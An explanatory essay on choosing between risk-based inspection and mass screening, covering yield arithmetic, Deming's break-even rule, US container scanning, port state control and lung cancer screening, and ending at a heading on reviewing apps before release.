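# Risk-Based Targeting or Screening Everyone: What Inspections Find, and How to Choose Which AI Systems to Review Before Release

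## How do inspection programmes choose whom to inspect, and what does yield measure?

An inspection is a check, usually by a public authority, on whether a business, product or person meets a rule, such as whether a kitchen is clean, a ship is seaworthy or a tax return is honest. *Risk-based regulation for all* (Ribas and Bermudez, 2022) points out that most regulators have the resources to inspect only a small part of the entities they regulate. Someone therefore has to choose whom to inspect, and that choice affects which violations inspectors find and which they miss.

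Philip Hampton reviewed Britain's business inspections for the Chancellor of the Exchequer. In *Reducing administrative burdens* (Hampton, 2005), he counted more than 3 million inspections a year by 63 national regulators and 468 local authorities, in a country with 3.8 million businesses. These inspections were spread unevenly. The Environment Agency inspected one pet cemetery eight times a year, while trading standards officers, who check things such as weights and measures for local councils, did not visit about 40% of the premises they had classed as high-risk.

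Inspection policies range from mass screening, which checks every member of a population whatever its estimated risk, to risk-based targeting, which selects whom to inspect by estimating how likely, or how harmful, a failure is. People who want outside checks on AI systems face the same choice. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) surveys thirteen audit schemes from other fields to see what AI auditing could learn from them, which makes it a convenient source of real cases.

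### The ways of choosing

The simplest rule is to inspect everyone. Every US nursing home, for example, faces recurring inspections under the Department of Health and Human Services. Raji and colleagues put audits of company financial statements and laboratory tests of children's products in the same class. Under this rule, nobody can complain of being singled out, and the only problems missed are those the inspection is too weak to detect. But inspecting everyone requires more staff, and the public inspectorates in the survey tend to wait for a complaint or a sign of risk because they lack the capacity for anything broader.

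A fixed cycle also reaches everyone, at a set frequency for each kind of subject. The Gaming Board for Great Britain had a policy of inspecting every casino twelve times a year, every bingo club three times a year and every supplier of gaming machines once every two years. (Casinos in fact received 21 visits on average in 1998–99.)

A random audit is an inspection whose subject is drawn by chance. Under a Federal Communications Commission scheme, for example, private laboratories re-test randomly chosen telecommunications equipment after it has reached the US market. Random audits are a poor way to catch offenders if offenders are rare, but their results describe the whole population. Ayaydın (2023), in *Towards an Assessment Framework for Inspection Strategies*, a master's thesis prompted by a question from the Dutch food authority, distinguishes random inspection, which is for learning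 about a sector as a whole, from risk-based inspection, which is for catching violations.

Inspectors also respond to complaints and accidents. The US Food and Drug Administration audits clinical trials in response to complaints, and about half of the inspections by the field arm of Britain's Health and Safety Executive followed an accident or a particular threat. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of US nursing homes in which investigated complaints predicted how the homes did at later inspections. But some groups complain more than others. Residents of low-income and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to report bad streets to a city hotline, whereas early complaints to the US consumer finance regulator were, if anything, more frequent from minority neighbourhoods. An authority that relies on complaints has to measure this bias, because it cannot safely guess even the direction.

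A legal threshold lets the legislature decide who is subject to inspection. The Environment Agency was responsible for the environmental conduct of every business in England and Wales, but most of its inspection programme covered only activities that legally required a permit. Such a threshold is easy to apply and everyone can see where it is, which also helps firms that want to stay just below it.

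Risk tiers sort the population into a few classes and set an inspection frequency for each. British trading standards services used three tiers. In 2002–03 their officers visited about 60% of high-risk premises, 29% of medium-risk ones and 10% of low-risk ones. But low-risk premises were so numerous that they still received more inspections in total than high-risk ones, over 71,000 against 35,000 according to Hampton.

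A statistical score goes further and gives every subject its own number. One such score, for which Brazil's telecommunications regulator, Anatel, was the test case, ranks municipalities by how far complaints about mobile service exceed the level expected there. In practice, programmes mix these methods, and a score often determines only how frequently each subject is inspected in a cycle that eventually reaches everyone.

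### How a risk score is built

Any score depends on a definition of risk, which usually has two parts. Blanc's doctoral thesis on inspection reform, *From chasing violations to managing risks* (2016), defines risk as the likelihood that a hazard does harm, combined with the size of that harm, meaning how many people it affects and how badly. Blanc argues that authorities get worse results if they consider only one part, or if they count broken rules instead of actual effects.

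In the simplest version the score is a multiplication:

risk = probability of failure × consequence of failure

Suppose (the figures are invented) that a bakery has a one-in-five chance of a labelling fault that would cost its customers £100, and a cold store has a one-in-200 chance of an outbreak that would cost £100,000. The expected harm is £20 for the bakery and £500 for the cold store. An inspector who ranks by probability alone would choose the bakery, while one who ranks by expected harm would choose the cold store. The second inspector would, on average, find nothing wrong at 199 out of 200 such places. A programme that targets rare but serious harms can therefore be well targeted and still find nothing wrong in most of its inspections.

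Programmes commonly estimate the probability from past results and features of the subject. Under its Operator and Pollution Risk Appraisal (OPRA) scheme, the Environment Agency assessed industrial sites on the nature of the activity, the location, the level of discharges the permit allowed and the quality of management. When Hampton described the scheme, the agency was about to add a rating based on recent inspections. Operators with good scores paid lower charges and received fewer visits, and some firms began using the score to judge their own compliance managers.

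Hampton wanted every regulator to have a risk-assessment method of this kind. He said it should be open to scrutiny, preferably mathematical, and up to date, and should weigh past performance as well as future risk. A regulator should count a certificate or an accreditation in the assessment only if evidence shows that it makes a material difference to the outcome.

The Brazilian score shows the mathematics in a small space. The raw material is the complaint rate in each municipality, which Ribas and Bermudez write as *x*ᵢ for municipality *i*. A high rate alone is ambiguous, because a fault that affects a whole region will push up complaints in every town in it, and sending an inspector to one of those towns would be a waste. So they first work out an expected rate for each town from the rates in the places connected with it:

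*y*ᵢ = Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *x*ⱼ

Here *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight that town *j* has in forming the expectation for town *i*, and the weights for each town add up to one. The score is then the ratio of the observed rate to the expected one:

*d*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ / *y*ᵢ

They prefer a ratio to a difference because the same difference can matter much more in one town than in another. A town with 2 complaints per million consumers where 1 is expected and a town with 101 where 100 are expected are both over by one complaint per million, but the first has double the expected rate and the second is only 1% over. The ratio is less reliable in towns with small numbers, where a handful of chance complaints can double it. It also measures only how unusual a town's complaints are, not how much harm lies behind them, so it is at best the probability half of a risk score.

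After scoring every subject, the authority ranks them and sets a cut-off. It can work down the list until its inspectors have no days left, which fixes the workload, or it can visit everyone above a given score, which keeps the standard constant but lets the workload vary.

The results of this year's visits feed into next year's scores, so if inspectors visit only high scorers, the authority learns more about them and nothing new about the rest. Ayaydın warns that an inspectorate may miss information in this way if it plans each round on the results of the last risk-based round. Hampton's remedy was that risk assessment should always include a small element of random inspection, partly to test whether the assessment works and partly so that a business tempted to break the law knows a visit is always possible. A targeted programme's random share is the part of its inspections that the authority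 sets aside for random selection.

Ribas and Bermudez, citing earlier work by Blanc, report a consensus that random inspection is not a good option. This doesn't contradict Hampton's advice, because random inspection can be a bad way to run a whole programme and still be a good way to check risk scores.

### What yield measures

Yield is the share of inspections that find a real problem. Authorities like to quote it, but it is easy to misread. The example below uses an invented population to show the arithmetic.

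Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of items that have a problem before any inspection. In our example, 100 of 10,000 items have one, so the prevalence is 1%. Sensitivity is the share of those items that the inspection detects, which we set at 90%. Specificity is the share of sound items that it passes, which we set at 95%.

Now inspect everything. Of the 100 bad items the inspectors catch 90. Of the 9,900 sound items they wrongly flag 5%, which makes 495 false alarms. They end up with 585 flags, of which 90 are real, so the predictive value, the share of flagged cases that really have the problem, is about 15%. This is a low figure for a fairly accurate test. The reason is that sound items outnumber bad ones by 99 to 1, and a small error rate on a very large group produces more flags than a high success rate on a tiny one. In general:

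predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Next suppose that the authority has a risk score, and that the tenth of the population with the highest scores holds 50 of the 100 bad items, a prevalence of 5%. The same test, with the same accuracy, now finds 45 bad items in that tenth and raises about 48 false alarms, so nearly half of the flagged items are bad.

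| Whom the authority inspects | Inspections | Bad items present | Bad items found | False alarms | Predictive value | Yield per inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 | 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% | 0.9% |
| The riskiest tenth | 1,000 | 50 | 45 | about 48 | 49% | 4.5% |
| The other nine tenths | 9,000 | 50 | 45 | about 448 | 9% | 0.5% |
| A random tenth, on average | 1,000 | 10 | 9 | about 50 | 15% | 0.9% |

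With the same test and the same 1,000 inspections, targeting finds five times as many bad items as a random draw would, because bad items are more common among the items it selects.

But half of the 100 bad items are in the nine tenths that inspectors don't examine, and the test misses another 5 among the items they do. Targeting therefore raises the yield but lets 55 bad items through, compared with 10 under mass screening. Whether finding the other 45 would be worth 9,000 more inspections and about 448 more false alarms depends on what an inspection costs and how much harm a missed item does.

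The authority cannot tell from its own records how many problems it missed. It knows that it made 1,000 visits and confirmed 45 problems, but it doesn't know about the 50 bad items elsewhere because it didn't inspect them. Its yield would be just as high if there were 500. Random audits can supply the missing number, which is why they are the standard for judging a targeted programme.

Yield also depends on the denominator. The same visits to the riskiest tenth give a yield of 4.5% per inspection and 49% per flag (the predictive value), and an agency could truthfully report either. Where some inspections take an hour and others a month, yield per unit of cost is the fairer comparison. Yield can be low because few items are bad or because the test misses many of them. In the example, halving the test's sensitivity would halve the yield per inspection, even though the number of bad items stays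 the same.

Deterrence makes yield even harder to interpret, because an inspectorate that frightens everyone into compliance will find very little. In the 1980s the Gaming Board introduced more detailed "major reviews" for riskier premises, but by 1997 it had carried out hardly any, because inspectors so seldom reported anything seriously wrong at a casino. The Board responded by inspecting London casinos more often. Hampton took this as the habit of a regulator that could not stop inspecting, and he may well have been right. But casinos may also have behaved because an inspector came by every few weeks, and we cannot tell from the find rate alone which explanation is correct.

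Hampton's best-known illustration has the same structure as the invented example. In 2002–03 trading standards officers made 18,600 inspections of traders' weights and found 6% of them inaccurate, and made 370,000 inspections of alcohol measures and found 2% inaccurate. These inspections covered 10% of the weights and 22% of the measures. Hampton calculated that checking 20% of the weights and 5% of the measures would have needed a quarter of a million fewer inspections.

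That is correct, and the yield per inspection would have risen from about 2.2% to about 3.2% if the error rates had stayed the same. But on the same assumption, officers would have found fewer inaccurate weights and measures, about 3,900 instead of 8,500. Hampton mentions briefly that the makers of most alcohol measures design them to fail in the customer's favour, so the missed faults would mostly have done customers no harm. His case for moving the inspectors depends on this low harm, because the find rates alone would not have justified it.

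### How risk-based inspection became official policy

Academics accepted the idea before governments did. According to Hampton, they had broadly agreed since the early 1990s that risk should guide what regulators do. He singles out *Responsive Regulation*, a 1992 book by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite that describes enforcement as a pyramid. A regulator starts with persuasion and moves up to inspections, notices and penalties as the risk grows or the business refuses to comply. Blanc recounts that several post-communist governments began to reform their inspectorates in the late 1990s, with the World Bank Group supporting much of the work.

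Hampton's review turned the idea into British policy. He was asked to reduce what inspections and forms cost businesses without making regulation less effective, so relief for compliant firms was an aim from the start. He found that 36 of the 63 national regulators used some kind of risk assessment, and that only 25 rewarded good performers with fewer visits or lighter reporting. He cited the Environment Agency as an example of what could change. Its yearly inspections of waste sites fell from 125,000 to 84,000 after it adopted a risk assessment for them.

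Hampton's rule was that "no inspection should take place without a reason", and he estimated that his proposals could remove up to a third of inspections, around a million a year. Regulators were to spend the time they saved on advice. In the 2005 Budget, the government accepted all 35 recommendations, according to Brightmine's *Hampton and the regulators*, and HM Treasury promised to extend the risk-based approach to tax and customs. A Regulators' Compliance Code followed, and the National Audit Office's *Regulatory Quality* (2008) examined how five regulators had put the programme into practice.

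The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, spread risk-based inspection abroad. According to Ribas and Bermudez, its 2010 guidance already asked regulators to weigh both the probability and the consequences of non-compliance when allocating inspections, and a 2021 report urged them to use data analysis to do so. Blanc counts the OECD's *Best Practice Principles for Regulatory Enforcement and Inspections*, which he dates to 2015, alongside Hampton as one of the major steps towards risk-based inspection. But more than a decade after Hampton, he still treated the claim that risk-based inspection gives equal or better outcomes at lower cost as a proposition to test, and he warned that it is very hard to attribute a change in safety or health to the way inspectors choose their targets.

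In food control the approach is binding law across the European Union. Ayaydın dates the duty on national inspectorates to 2004. The present rule is Article 9 of *Regulation (EU) 2017/625 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), under which authorities must carry out controls on all operators "regularly, on a risk basis and with appropriate frequency". They must take account of:

- the risks of the goods, the activities, the location and the substances in use
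- any sign that consumers might be misled
- the operator's record at earlier controls
- the reliability and results of the operator's own checks, including private quality assurance schemes
- any other information that points to non-compliance

Article 9 also requires regular controls aimed at deliberate fraud, and inspectors must generally come unannounced. A low-risk bakery can expect fewer visits than a slaughterhouse, but it is not exempt, because the rule covers "all operators". Article 9 itself does not set the number of visits or a formula for the score.

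Omnibus X is a proposed package of amendments to EU food law. The European Parliament's summary of the proposal, *Amending certain Regulations as regards the simplification and strengthening* (2025), lists changes to official controls, such as the accreditation of laboratories and the release of part of a plant consignment at the border while checks on the rest continue, but no change to how authorities choose whom to inspect. The package was not yet law in late November 2026. Member states had agreed their position in September, and FoodNavigator's *Omnibus X* (2026) reported that negotiations were still waiting for the Parliament to adopt its own.

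## When is it worth inspecting everything?

An inspection costs money whether or not it finds anything, and a problem that nobody catches costs money later. W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who advised manufacturers on quality, turned this comparison into a rule for factories that buy parts in bulk. A factory should inspect every incoming part if the prevalence of bad ones is above a certain level, and none if it is below. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) gives the level, following Deming's book *Out of the Crisis*:

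break-even prevalence = cost of inspecting one item / cost of letting one bad item pass

The rule comes from comparing the cost of inspecting every part with the cost of inspecting none. A factory that inspects everything pays for one inspection per part, plus a replacement for each bad part. A factory that inspects nothing pays for a repair and a replacement whenever a bad part spoils a finished product. The replacement costs the same either way, so it doesn't affect the choice. Inspection is therefore worthwhile when the prevalence of bad parts multiplied by the cost of a repair exceeds the cost of one inspection.

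In one of Deming's examples, a television maker tested every integrated circuit it bought, at 30 cents each. Repairing a set with a bad circuit cost $30, so the break-even prevalence was 1%, but only 0.015% of the circuits were bad. The firm spent 30 cents per circuit to avoid an average repair cost of less than half a cent. With 60 circuits in each set, it lost nearly $18 per television. In another example from the same book, a department store could check a transaction for 25 cents or correct a mistake later for $500. The break-even prevalence was one in 2,000, and one transaction in 1,000 contained a mistake, so the store should have checked everything, even though 999 checks in 1,000 would find nothing.

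The rule assumes that prevalence is stable, that inspection is always accurate, and that items are independent, so finding one bad part doesn't change the chance that the next is bad. Under these conditions, there is no reason to inspect only half the parts, because if inspecting one is worthwhile then so is inspecting the next. According to Baudin (2017), Deming denounced acceptance sampling, in which a buyer accepts or rejects a whole delivery after testing a few items, as a waste of money. Even under "inspect none", the buyer must still check enough parts to know that the supplier's process is stable, as SPC for Excel points out. Hampton's small element of random inspection serves a similar purpose.

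Restaurants and tax returns vary more than circuits from one production line, so an authority has to apply the rule to each risk group separately. In the earlier invented population of 10,000 items, prevalence was 5% in the riskiest tenth and about 0.56% in the rest. If the break-even prevalence is 1%, inspecting the riskiest tenth brings a large gain and inspecting the rest loses money. Inspecting everything would only break even, because the average prevalence is also 1%. If the break-even prevalence were 0.3%, both groups would be worth inspecting. Mass screening is the right policy when even the lowest-risk group is above break-even and the authority has enough staff.

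### When the inspection makes mistakes

An inspection with 50% sensitivity prevents only half of the harm that a perfect one would. It may also flag sound items, and each false alarm has a cost, such as a delayed shipment. With both kinds of mistake included, one more inspection is worthwhile if:

prevalence × sensitivity × avoidable harm > cost of inspection + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity) × cost of a false alarm

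Solving for prevalence gives:

break-even prevalence = [cost of inspection + (1 − specificity) × cost of a false alarm] / [sensitivity × avoidable harm + (1 − specificity) × cost of a false alarm]

If the inspection is perfect, this is Deming's rule again. If false alarms cost nothing, it reduces to the cost of inspection divided by the product of sensitivity and avoidable harm. Avoidable harm is the harm that someone would prevent after an inspection found the problem. It is less than the total harm if the authority cannot act on what it finds, or if the same harm would happen another way.

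If a review costs $1 million, detects half of the serious problems, and saves $500 million for each one it detects, the break-even prevalence is 1 / (0.5 × 500), or 0.4%, ignoring false alarms. The review is worth its cost if more than one product in 250 has such a problem. The table shows how this threshold changes with the harm or the sensitivity.

| Sensitivity | Avoidable harm | Break-even prevalence | Yield per inspection at break-even |
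|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $500 million | 0.4% (1 in 250) | 0.2% |
| 50% | $5 billion | 0.04% (1 in 2,500) | 0.02% |
| 50% | $50 million | 4% (1 in 25) | 2% |
| 5% | $500 million | 4% (1 in 25) | 0.2% |
| 5% | $5 billion | 0.4% (1 in 250) | 0.02% |
| 100% | $500 million | 0.2% (1 in 500) | 0.2% |

A tenfold rise in harm lowers the break-even prevalence tenfold, and a tenfold fall in sensitivity raises it tenfold. Sensitivity here is 50% and can't exceed 100%, so a better test could at most halve the break-even prevalence.

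False alarms can cost more than the review itself. If the review wrongly flags 5% of sound products and each false alarm costs $10 million, the break-even prevalence rises from 0.4% to about 0.6%. At $100 million per false alarm, it rises to about 2.4%.

The last column of the table shows why a low yield is not in itself a reason to stop. Yield is prevalence × sensitivity, so (leaving false alarms aside) an inspection breaks even when its yield equals its cost divided by the avoidable harm. For the $1 million review, that is 0.2%, or one real problem in 500 reviews. Even 100 clean reviews in a row would be weak evidence for closing the programme, because a programme running exactly at break-even would have an 82% chance of producing them. Yield also leaves out any problems that the prospect of an inspection deters.

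The value of an inspection depends on the share of problems it detects as well as on the size of the possible disaster, though people who argue for inspections often point to the size. At the same price, a test that detects 5% of $5 billion problems needs the same prevalence to break even as one that detects 50% of $500 million problems, and a test that detects nothing is worthless however large the harm. When a test detects few or no problems, the money may do more good if spent on a better test. A review that detected ten times as many problems would be equally good value at ten times the price.

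### Scanning every container bound for the United States

After the attacks of September 2001, American officials feared that terrorists would hide a nuclear weapon in a shipping container. Congress responded in 2007 by requiring mass screening, and the rule is now in the U.S. Code under *Screening and scanning of cargo containers*. No container may enter the country by sea unless someone has scanned it with both a radiation detector and an imaging machine at a foreign port before loading. The deadline was 1 July 2012. The same section also requires risk-based targeting, in which the government must identify high-risk containers and scan or search all of them before they leave an American port.

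Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the agency responsible, began trials in October 2007. *Supply Chain Security* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that no port had reached 100%.

| Port | Share of all US-bound containers, 2008 | Average share of the port's US-bound containers imaged |
|---|---|---|
| Qasim, Pakistan | 0.3% | 86% |
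| Puerto Cortes, Honduras | 1.9% | 78% |
| Southampton, UK | 0.2% | 56% |
| Busan, South Korea | 7.4% | 5% |
| Hong Kong | 9.2% | 3% |

The scan took only three to five minutes. But Hong Kong and Busan each allowed scanning at only one terminal, and drivers there who worried about radiation could refuse to pass through the imaging machine. Big ports also handle many containers that move from one ship to another and never pass a gate where a scanner could stand. At Southampton, moving a container from a train to a truck for scanning cost about $60, and the port stopped scanning containers that came by rail. Singapore withdrew before scanning anything, and the port of Salalah in Oman postponed its trial indefinitely. By June 2009 the US government had spent about $100 million.

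The trials also took effort away from targeting. According to GAO, the foreign government at one port became less willing to help CBP find and open suspicious containers under an older agreement. British customs withdrew its officers from the Southampton trial because the work kept them from duties such as looking for drugs.

Security Magazine's *U.S.-Bound Cargo Screening Delayed Until 2014* reported early estimates of the cost of scanning everything that ranged from $200 million to at least $16 billion. In 2016, the Congressional Budget Office's fuller analysis, *Scanning and Imaging Shipping Containers Overseas*, put the cost of equipping all 453 foreign ports that load containers for the United States at $22–32 billion over ten years, or $150–220 per container. Equipping only the 121 busiest ports and sending all cargo through them would cost $12–22 billion. If other countries demanded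 the same treatment for American exports, the cost of scanning at all 453 ports could rise to $37–63 billion. CBP's existing practice of imaging the riskiest 5% or so of containers would cost about $1.3 billion. Targeting saves money because it lets about 95% of containers through without imaging them. Each image still costs around $200, which is within the range for scanning everything.

GAO cites studies that put the cost of an attack on an American port with a weapon of mass destruction at between $58 billion and $1 trillion. If a scan costs $220 and an attack $58 billion, then by Deming's rule scanning everything breaks even when one container in about 264 million holds a weapon. At CBO's figure of 12 million containers a year, that is one weapon every 22 years. If a scan costs $150 and an attack $1 trillion, break-even is one container in 6.7 billion, or one weapon roughly every 550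 years.

Both results assume that the scan never misses and that nothing else would have caught the weapon. But CBP already checks arriving containers for radiation and images those it considers high-risk, so the overseas scan adds protection only against weapons that these checks would miss or catch too late. If it prevented only one attack in ten, the break-even rates would rise to about one weapon every two years and one every 55 years. One every two years is hard to believe, but one every 55 years is at least arguable, given how little anyone knows about the threat.

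Nobody can measure the true rate. GAO knew of no case in which anyone had used a container to carry such a weapon, and CBP considered the likelihood low. Even finding no weapon in 100 million containers would not be enough to tell a rate of one in a billion from one in 6.7 billion. The other assumptions fail too, because a smuggler, unlike a faulty circuit, can react to the inspection. CBO warned that more scanning of sea containers could push smugglers towards trucks, private yachts, aircraft or tunnels, and it called the effect on smuggling unclear. Every weapon that took another route would reduce the avoidable harm in the formula.

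False alarms would add to the work. If imaging wrongly flagged 1% of containers (an invented rate), officers would have to examine 120,000 extra containers each year.

Supporters of the mandate worried most about the containers that CBP was not imaging. "We could be missing the bomb," one of them warned in Security Magazine. CBP's risk score relies on what carriers and importers declare about their cargo, and a careful smuggler would presumably choose a shipment that looked ordinary on paper. Even an honest declaration may be wrong by the time the ship sails, because somebody could tamper with the container each time it changes hands. Imaging can also reveal a weapon whose shielding hides it from a radiation detector. Scanning abroad finds a weapon before it reaches an American harbour, which is the main argument against imaging every container on arrival, a cheaper option that would cost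 an extra $4–8 billion over ten years.

Opponents questioned both the threat and the machines. The Heritage Foundation's *Scanning for Common Sense* argued that terrorists with a nuclear weapon would be very unlikely to put it in a container that a shipper could lose or misdirect. Todd Owen, then a senior CBP official, told FreightWaves that the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach had only ten imaging machines between them, and that every machine he had seen needed a person to spot anomalies. That last objection is weaker now. In January 2026, a CBP official told Congress that artificial intelligence was helping to automate the analysis of scans, according to FedScoop's *CBP advancing use of scanning tech as ICE pulls some staffers away*.

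The opponents' main reply was that targeting by cargo data works well enough and costs much less. CBP receives details of each shipment 24 hours before loading, scores the risk and asks for scans of the containers it considers high-risk. By September 2024, 61 foreign ports were taking part in its programme for checking such containers before departure. Targeting is certainly cheaper, but nobody has shown that it works well enough. GAO's *Maritime Cargo Security* (2025) found that the Department of Homeland Security, CBP's parent department, had not fully assessed how well its approach worked and had no measurable goals to judge it by.

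The mandate has never taken effect. The U.S. Code allows the Secretary of Homeland Security to postpone it for two years at a time by certifying that at least two of six conditions hold, including too many false alarms and significant effects on trade. FreightWaves' *DHS waives deadline for 100% box scans* reported that Janet Napolitano used this power in 2012, citing harm to trade and a lack of space at foreign ports. Her successor, Jeh Johnson, called compliance "highly improbable" when he extended the deadline again in 2014, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Maritime cargo scanning mandate extended*. The department extended it again in 2016, but its letter committed to "work towards" full scanning, as quoted in The Maritime Executive's *The 100 Percent Solution*, and it asked for ideas on how to get there.

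The requirement was still in the Code in June 2025 and in a later edition that PolicyRisk reproduces, but practice has hardly changed. In *Mid-term money-saver*, Chirls reported in 2026 that CBP physically inspects only 3–5% of containers, and described a new Department of Transportation plan to pre-screen imports so cargo can move faster.

Congress has nevertheless set the same goal for the land border. A 2021 law required CBP to plan for scanning all vehicles and rail containers entering by land, with a 2027 deadline. Mass screening is easier to justify there because inspectors regularly find smuggled drugs at the crossings. But MeriTalk's *Hassan Presses CBP Commissioner on Delays in NII Technology Deployment* reported that only 52 of 153 planned large scanners were fully operational in February 2025, and that staff shortages and breakdowns limited the use of installed scanners. By January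 2026, according to FedScoop, CBP was scanning 13% of passenger vehicles and 37% of commercial ones.

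## What do programmes find when they screen everyone or inspect the low-risk?

To apply the break-even rule to a low-risk group, an authority has to know how common problems are in that group, which it can learn only by inspecting some of its members. Several large programmes inspect low-risk groups and publish the results. The share of inspections that find a problem ranges from almost zero to 60%, though much of that difference comes from what each programme counts as a problem.

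### Ships in port

Under port State control, countries inspect foreign ships in their own ports because the country where a ship is registered (its flag State) may be unable or unwilling to enforce the international rules. European countries and Canada share this work under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU) and set the time between inspections by each ship's risk profile. According to the Paris MoU's *Selection scheme*, a high-risk ship is due five to six months after its last inspection, a standard-risk ship after 10 to 12 months and a low-risk ship after 24 to 36 months. Inspection is compulsory once that window has closed. Serious warning signs trigger an extra inspection before then.

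A ship becomes high-risk by collecting five points. The Danish Maritime Authority's *Ship risk profile* lists most of them:

- two for being a tanker, a bulk carrier or a passenger ship
- one for being more than 12 years old
- one or two for a flag on the MoU's black list
- one if the ship's recognised organisation, the body that surveys it on behalf of the flag State, performs poorly
- two if the shipping company performs poorly

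Past detentions also count. A 15-year-old bulk carrier under the flag of the Comoros has five points even before its own record is considered. To qualify as low-risk, a ship must instead meet every condition on a list. The conditions given by the Danish Maritime Authority include a white-list flag, a high-performing company and recognised organisation, at least one inspection in the past 36 months, and no more than five faults at any inspection in that period. All other ships are standard-risk. The MoU's computer system recalculates the profiles every night. According to the Paris MoU's *Ship Risk Profile*, a bad inspection of one ship can immediately affect others run by the same company.

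The Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 16,474 inspections in 2025. Inspectors found at least one deficiency, meaning any breach of the rules, in 9,879 of them (60%). In 688 (4.2%), they detained the ship, keeping it in port until the serious faults were dealt with. In a campaign on seafarers' wages and contracts in autumn 2024, inspectors detained only 30 of 3,863 ships (0.78%) over those issues. The yield of ship inspection is therefore 60%, 4% or less than 1%, depending on what counts as a finding.

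The annual report breaks detentions down by flag and ship type, but not by risk profile. (The MoU has the data. Maritime Professional's *Paris MOU's Vessel Inspection Data Now Available Online* (2015) described a new feature on its website that filters results by high, standard and low risk.) The nearest substitute is the flag. The MoU sorts flags into white, grey and black lists by their detentions over three years, and adding up the entries for 2023–2025 gives these rates:

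| Flag list | Inspections | Detentions | Detentions per inspection | Share of all detentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White (40 flags) | 45,218 | 1,439 | 3.2% | 72% |
| Grey (19 flags) | 1,677 | 101 | 6.0% | 5% |
| Black (10 flags) | 2,424 | 397 | 16.4% | 20% |

Flags with fewer than 30 inspections, which the MoU leaves off the lists, account for the remaining 3%.

Inspections of black-list ships were about five times as likely to end in detention as inspections of white-list ships. But white-list ships made up so much of the traffic that they accounted for nearly three quarters of all detentions. If the authorities had inspected only black-list ships, they would have made four times as many detentions per inspection but missed four in five of all detentions.

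The gap in detention rates between the lists is partly circular, because the MoU uses these same detentions to decide which list a flag belongs on. Rates also vary widely within the white list. Inspectors detained none of the 299 Cayman Islands ships they checked, but 5.9% of the Panamanian ones.

A ship's flag is also a cruder guide to risk than its full profile. The Tokyo MOU is the sister agreement for the Asia-Pacific region. Its *Preliminary results of CIC on ballast water management* (2026) reports that 26 of the 30 ships detained over ballast water in the campaign were high-risk, although most of the flags involved were on the Tokyo MOU's own list of high performers. These figures give the high-risk share of detentions, but calculating a yield would also require the number of high-risk ships that inspectors checked.

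In 2025, Paris MoU inspectors detained 1.4% of gas carriers, 2.7% of oil tankers and 6.8% of general cargo ships. Yet a gas carrier gets two risk points for its type, while a general cargo ship gets none. The points probably reflect how much harm an accident could do, since a fire on a gas carrier could do far more harm than one on a ship full of timber. If so, a low detention rate among gas carriers is no reason to inspect them less. Parts of the score may still be out of date. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive amending Directive 2009/16/EC on port State control* (2023) named the design of the risk profile among the system's problems and proposed to restructure it.

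### Lung scans and questionnaires for soldiers

Port inspectors rarely learn what happened to ships they passed. Medical trials follow all participants, including those whose scans were clear, so they can come closer to measuring the harm that screening prevents.

*To Screen or not to Screen* summarises the US National Lung Screening Trial, which compared low-dose CT scans (detailed images built from many X-rays) with ordinary chest X-rays. The trial enrolled 53,454 people, nearly all aged 55 to 74, who had smoked at least 30 pack-years (a pack a day for 30 years, or the equivalent) and either still smoked or had quit within the past 15 years. Each person was offered three yearly scans of one type. Lung cancer killed 356 of the 26,722 people in the CT group and 443 of the 26,732 in the X-ray group, so CT prevented about one lung cancer death for every 310 people offered it.

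That average combines very different results for high-risk and low-risk participants. Kovalchik and colleagues (2013), in *Targeting of Low-Dose CT Screening According to the Risk of Lung-Cancer Death*, divided the participants into fifths by their predicted risk of dying of lung cancer. Screening prevented one death for every 161 people in the highest-risk fifth and one for every 5,276 in the lowest, a 33-fold difference. For each death prevented, it wrongly flagged 65 people in the highest fifth and 1,648 in the lowest. All the participants were heavy smokers, so the lowest fifth was low-risk only compared with others in the trial.

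The figure of 5,276 is uncertain because it is based on very few cases. *Progress and prospects of early detection in lung cancer* reports that the trial detected almost no cancers in the lowest-risk fifth.

Later work has mostly tried to find the level of risk at which screening begins to help. *Evaluation of the Lung Cancer Risks at Which to Screen* sorted the same participants into tenths by risk, using cut-offs from the smokers in a different trial. In the lowest three tenths, nobody in either group died of lung cancer. The fourth, fifth and sixth tenths together had only 46 deaths, too few for a firm conclusion, and CT showed a consistent benefit only in the top three tenths. The paper proposed a threshold of a 1.51% risk of lung cancer over six years, which about a third of smokers exceed.

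A second large trial, NELSON, in the Netherlands and Belgium, compared CT with no screening. *Lung Cancer Screening in Asbestos-Exposed Populations* reports that lung-cancer deaths fell by 24% among men and 33% among women. *Deaths averted* pooled the trials and counted invitations instead of people. It estimates that one death was prevented per 577 invitations in the six more recent trials (95% confidence interval 368 to 1,042). The US trial's figure of 310 counts people, each invited three times, so it amounts to about 930 invitations per death prevented. That is worse than the pooled estimate, perhaps because the US comparison group was also having X-rays.

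*Deaths averted* recommends adjusting the average number of invitations needed to avert one death according to risk, so that people at twice the average risk would need about half as many invitations per death averted. By that reasoning, each invitation does steadily less good as risk falls, but screening never becomes useless.

Screening does even worse when the problem has not yet appeared. Rona and colleagues (2006) followed up members of the UK forces who had completed mental-health questionnaires before the Iraq war. They concluded in *Mental health screening in armed forces before the Iraq war and prevention of subsequent psychological morbidity* that screening before deployment would not have reduced later illness or predicted post-traumatic stress disorder.

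An example with invented figures shows why this is unsurprising. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 soldiers will develop the disorder after a deployment, and that a questionnaire beforehand flags 30% of them and 10% of everyone else. It flags 12 soldiers who will become ill and 96 who will not, a predictive value of 11%, and it misses the other 28 who will become ill. Keeping all 108 flagged soldiers at home would disrupt the careers of 96 who would not have become ill, and 28 of the 40 cases would still occur. Better questions might help a little, but a questionnaire given before deployment cannot detect the effects of what happens during it.

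### Apps before release

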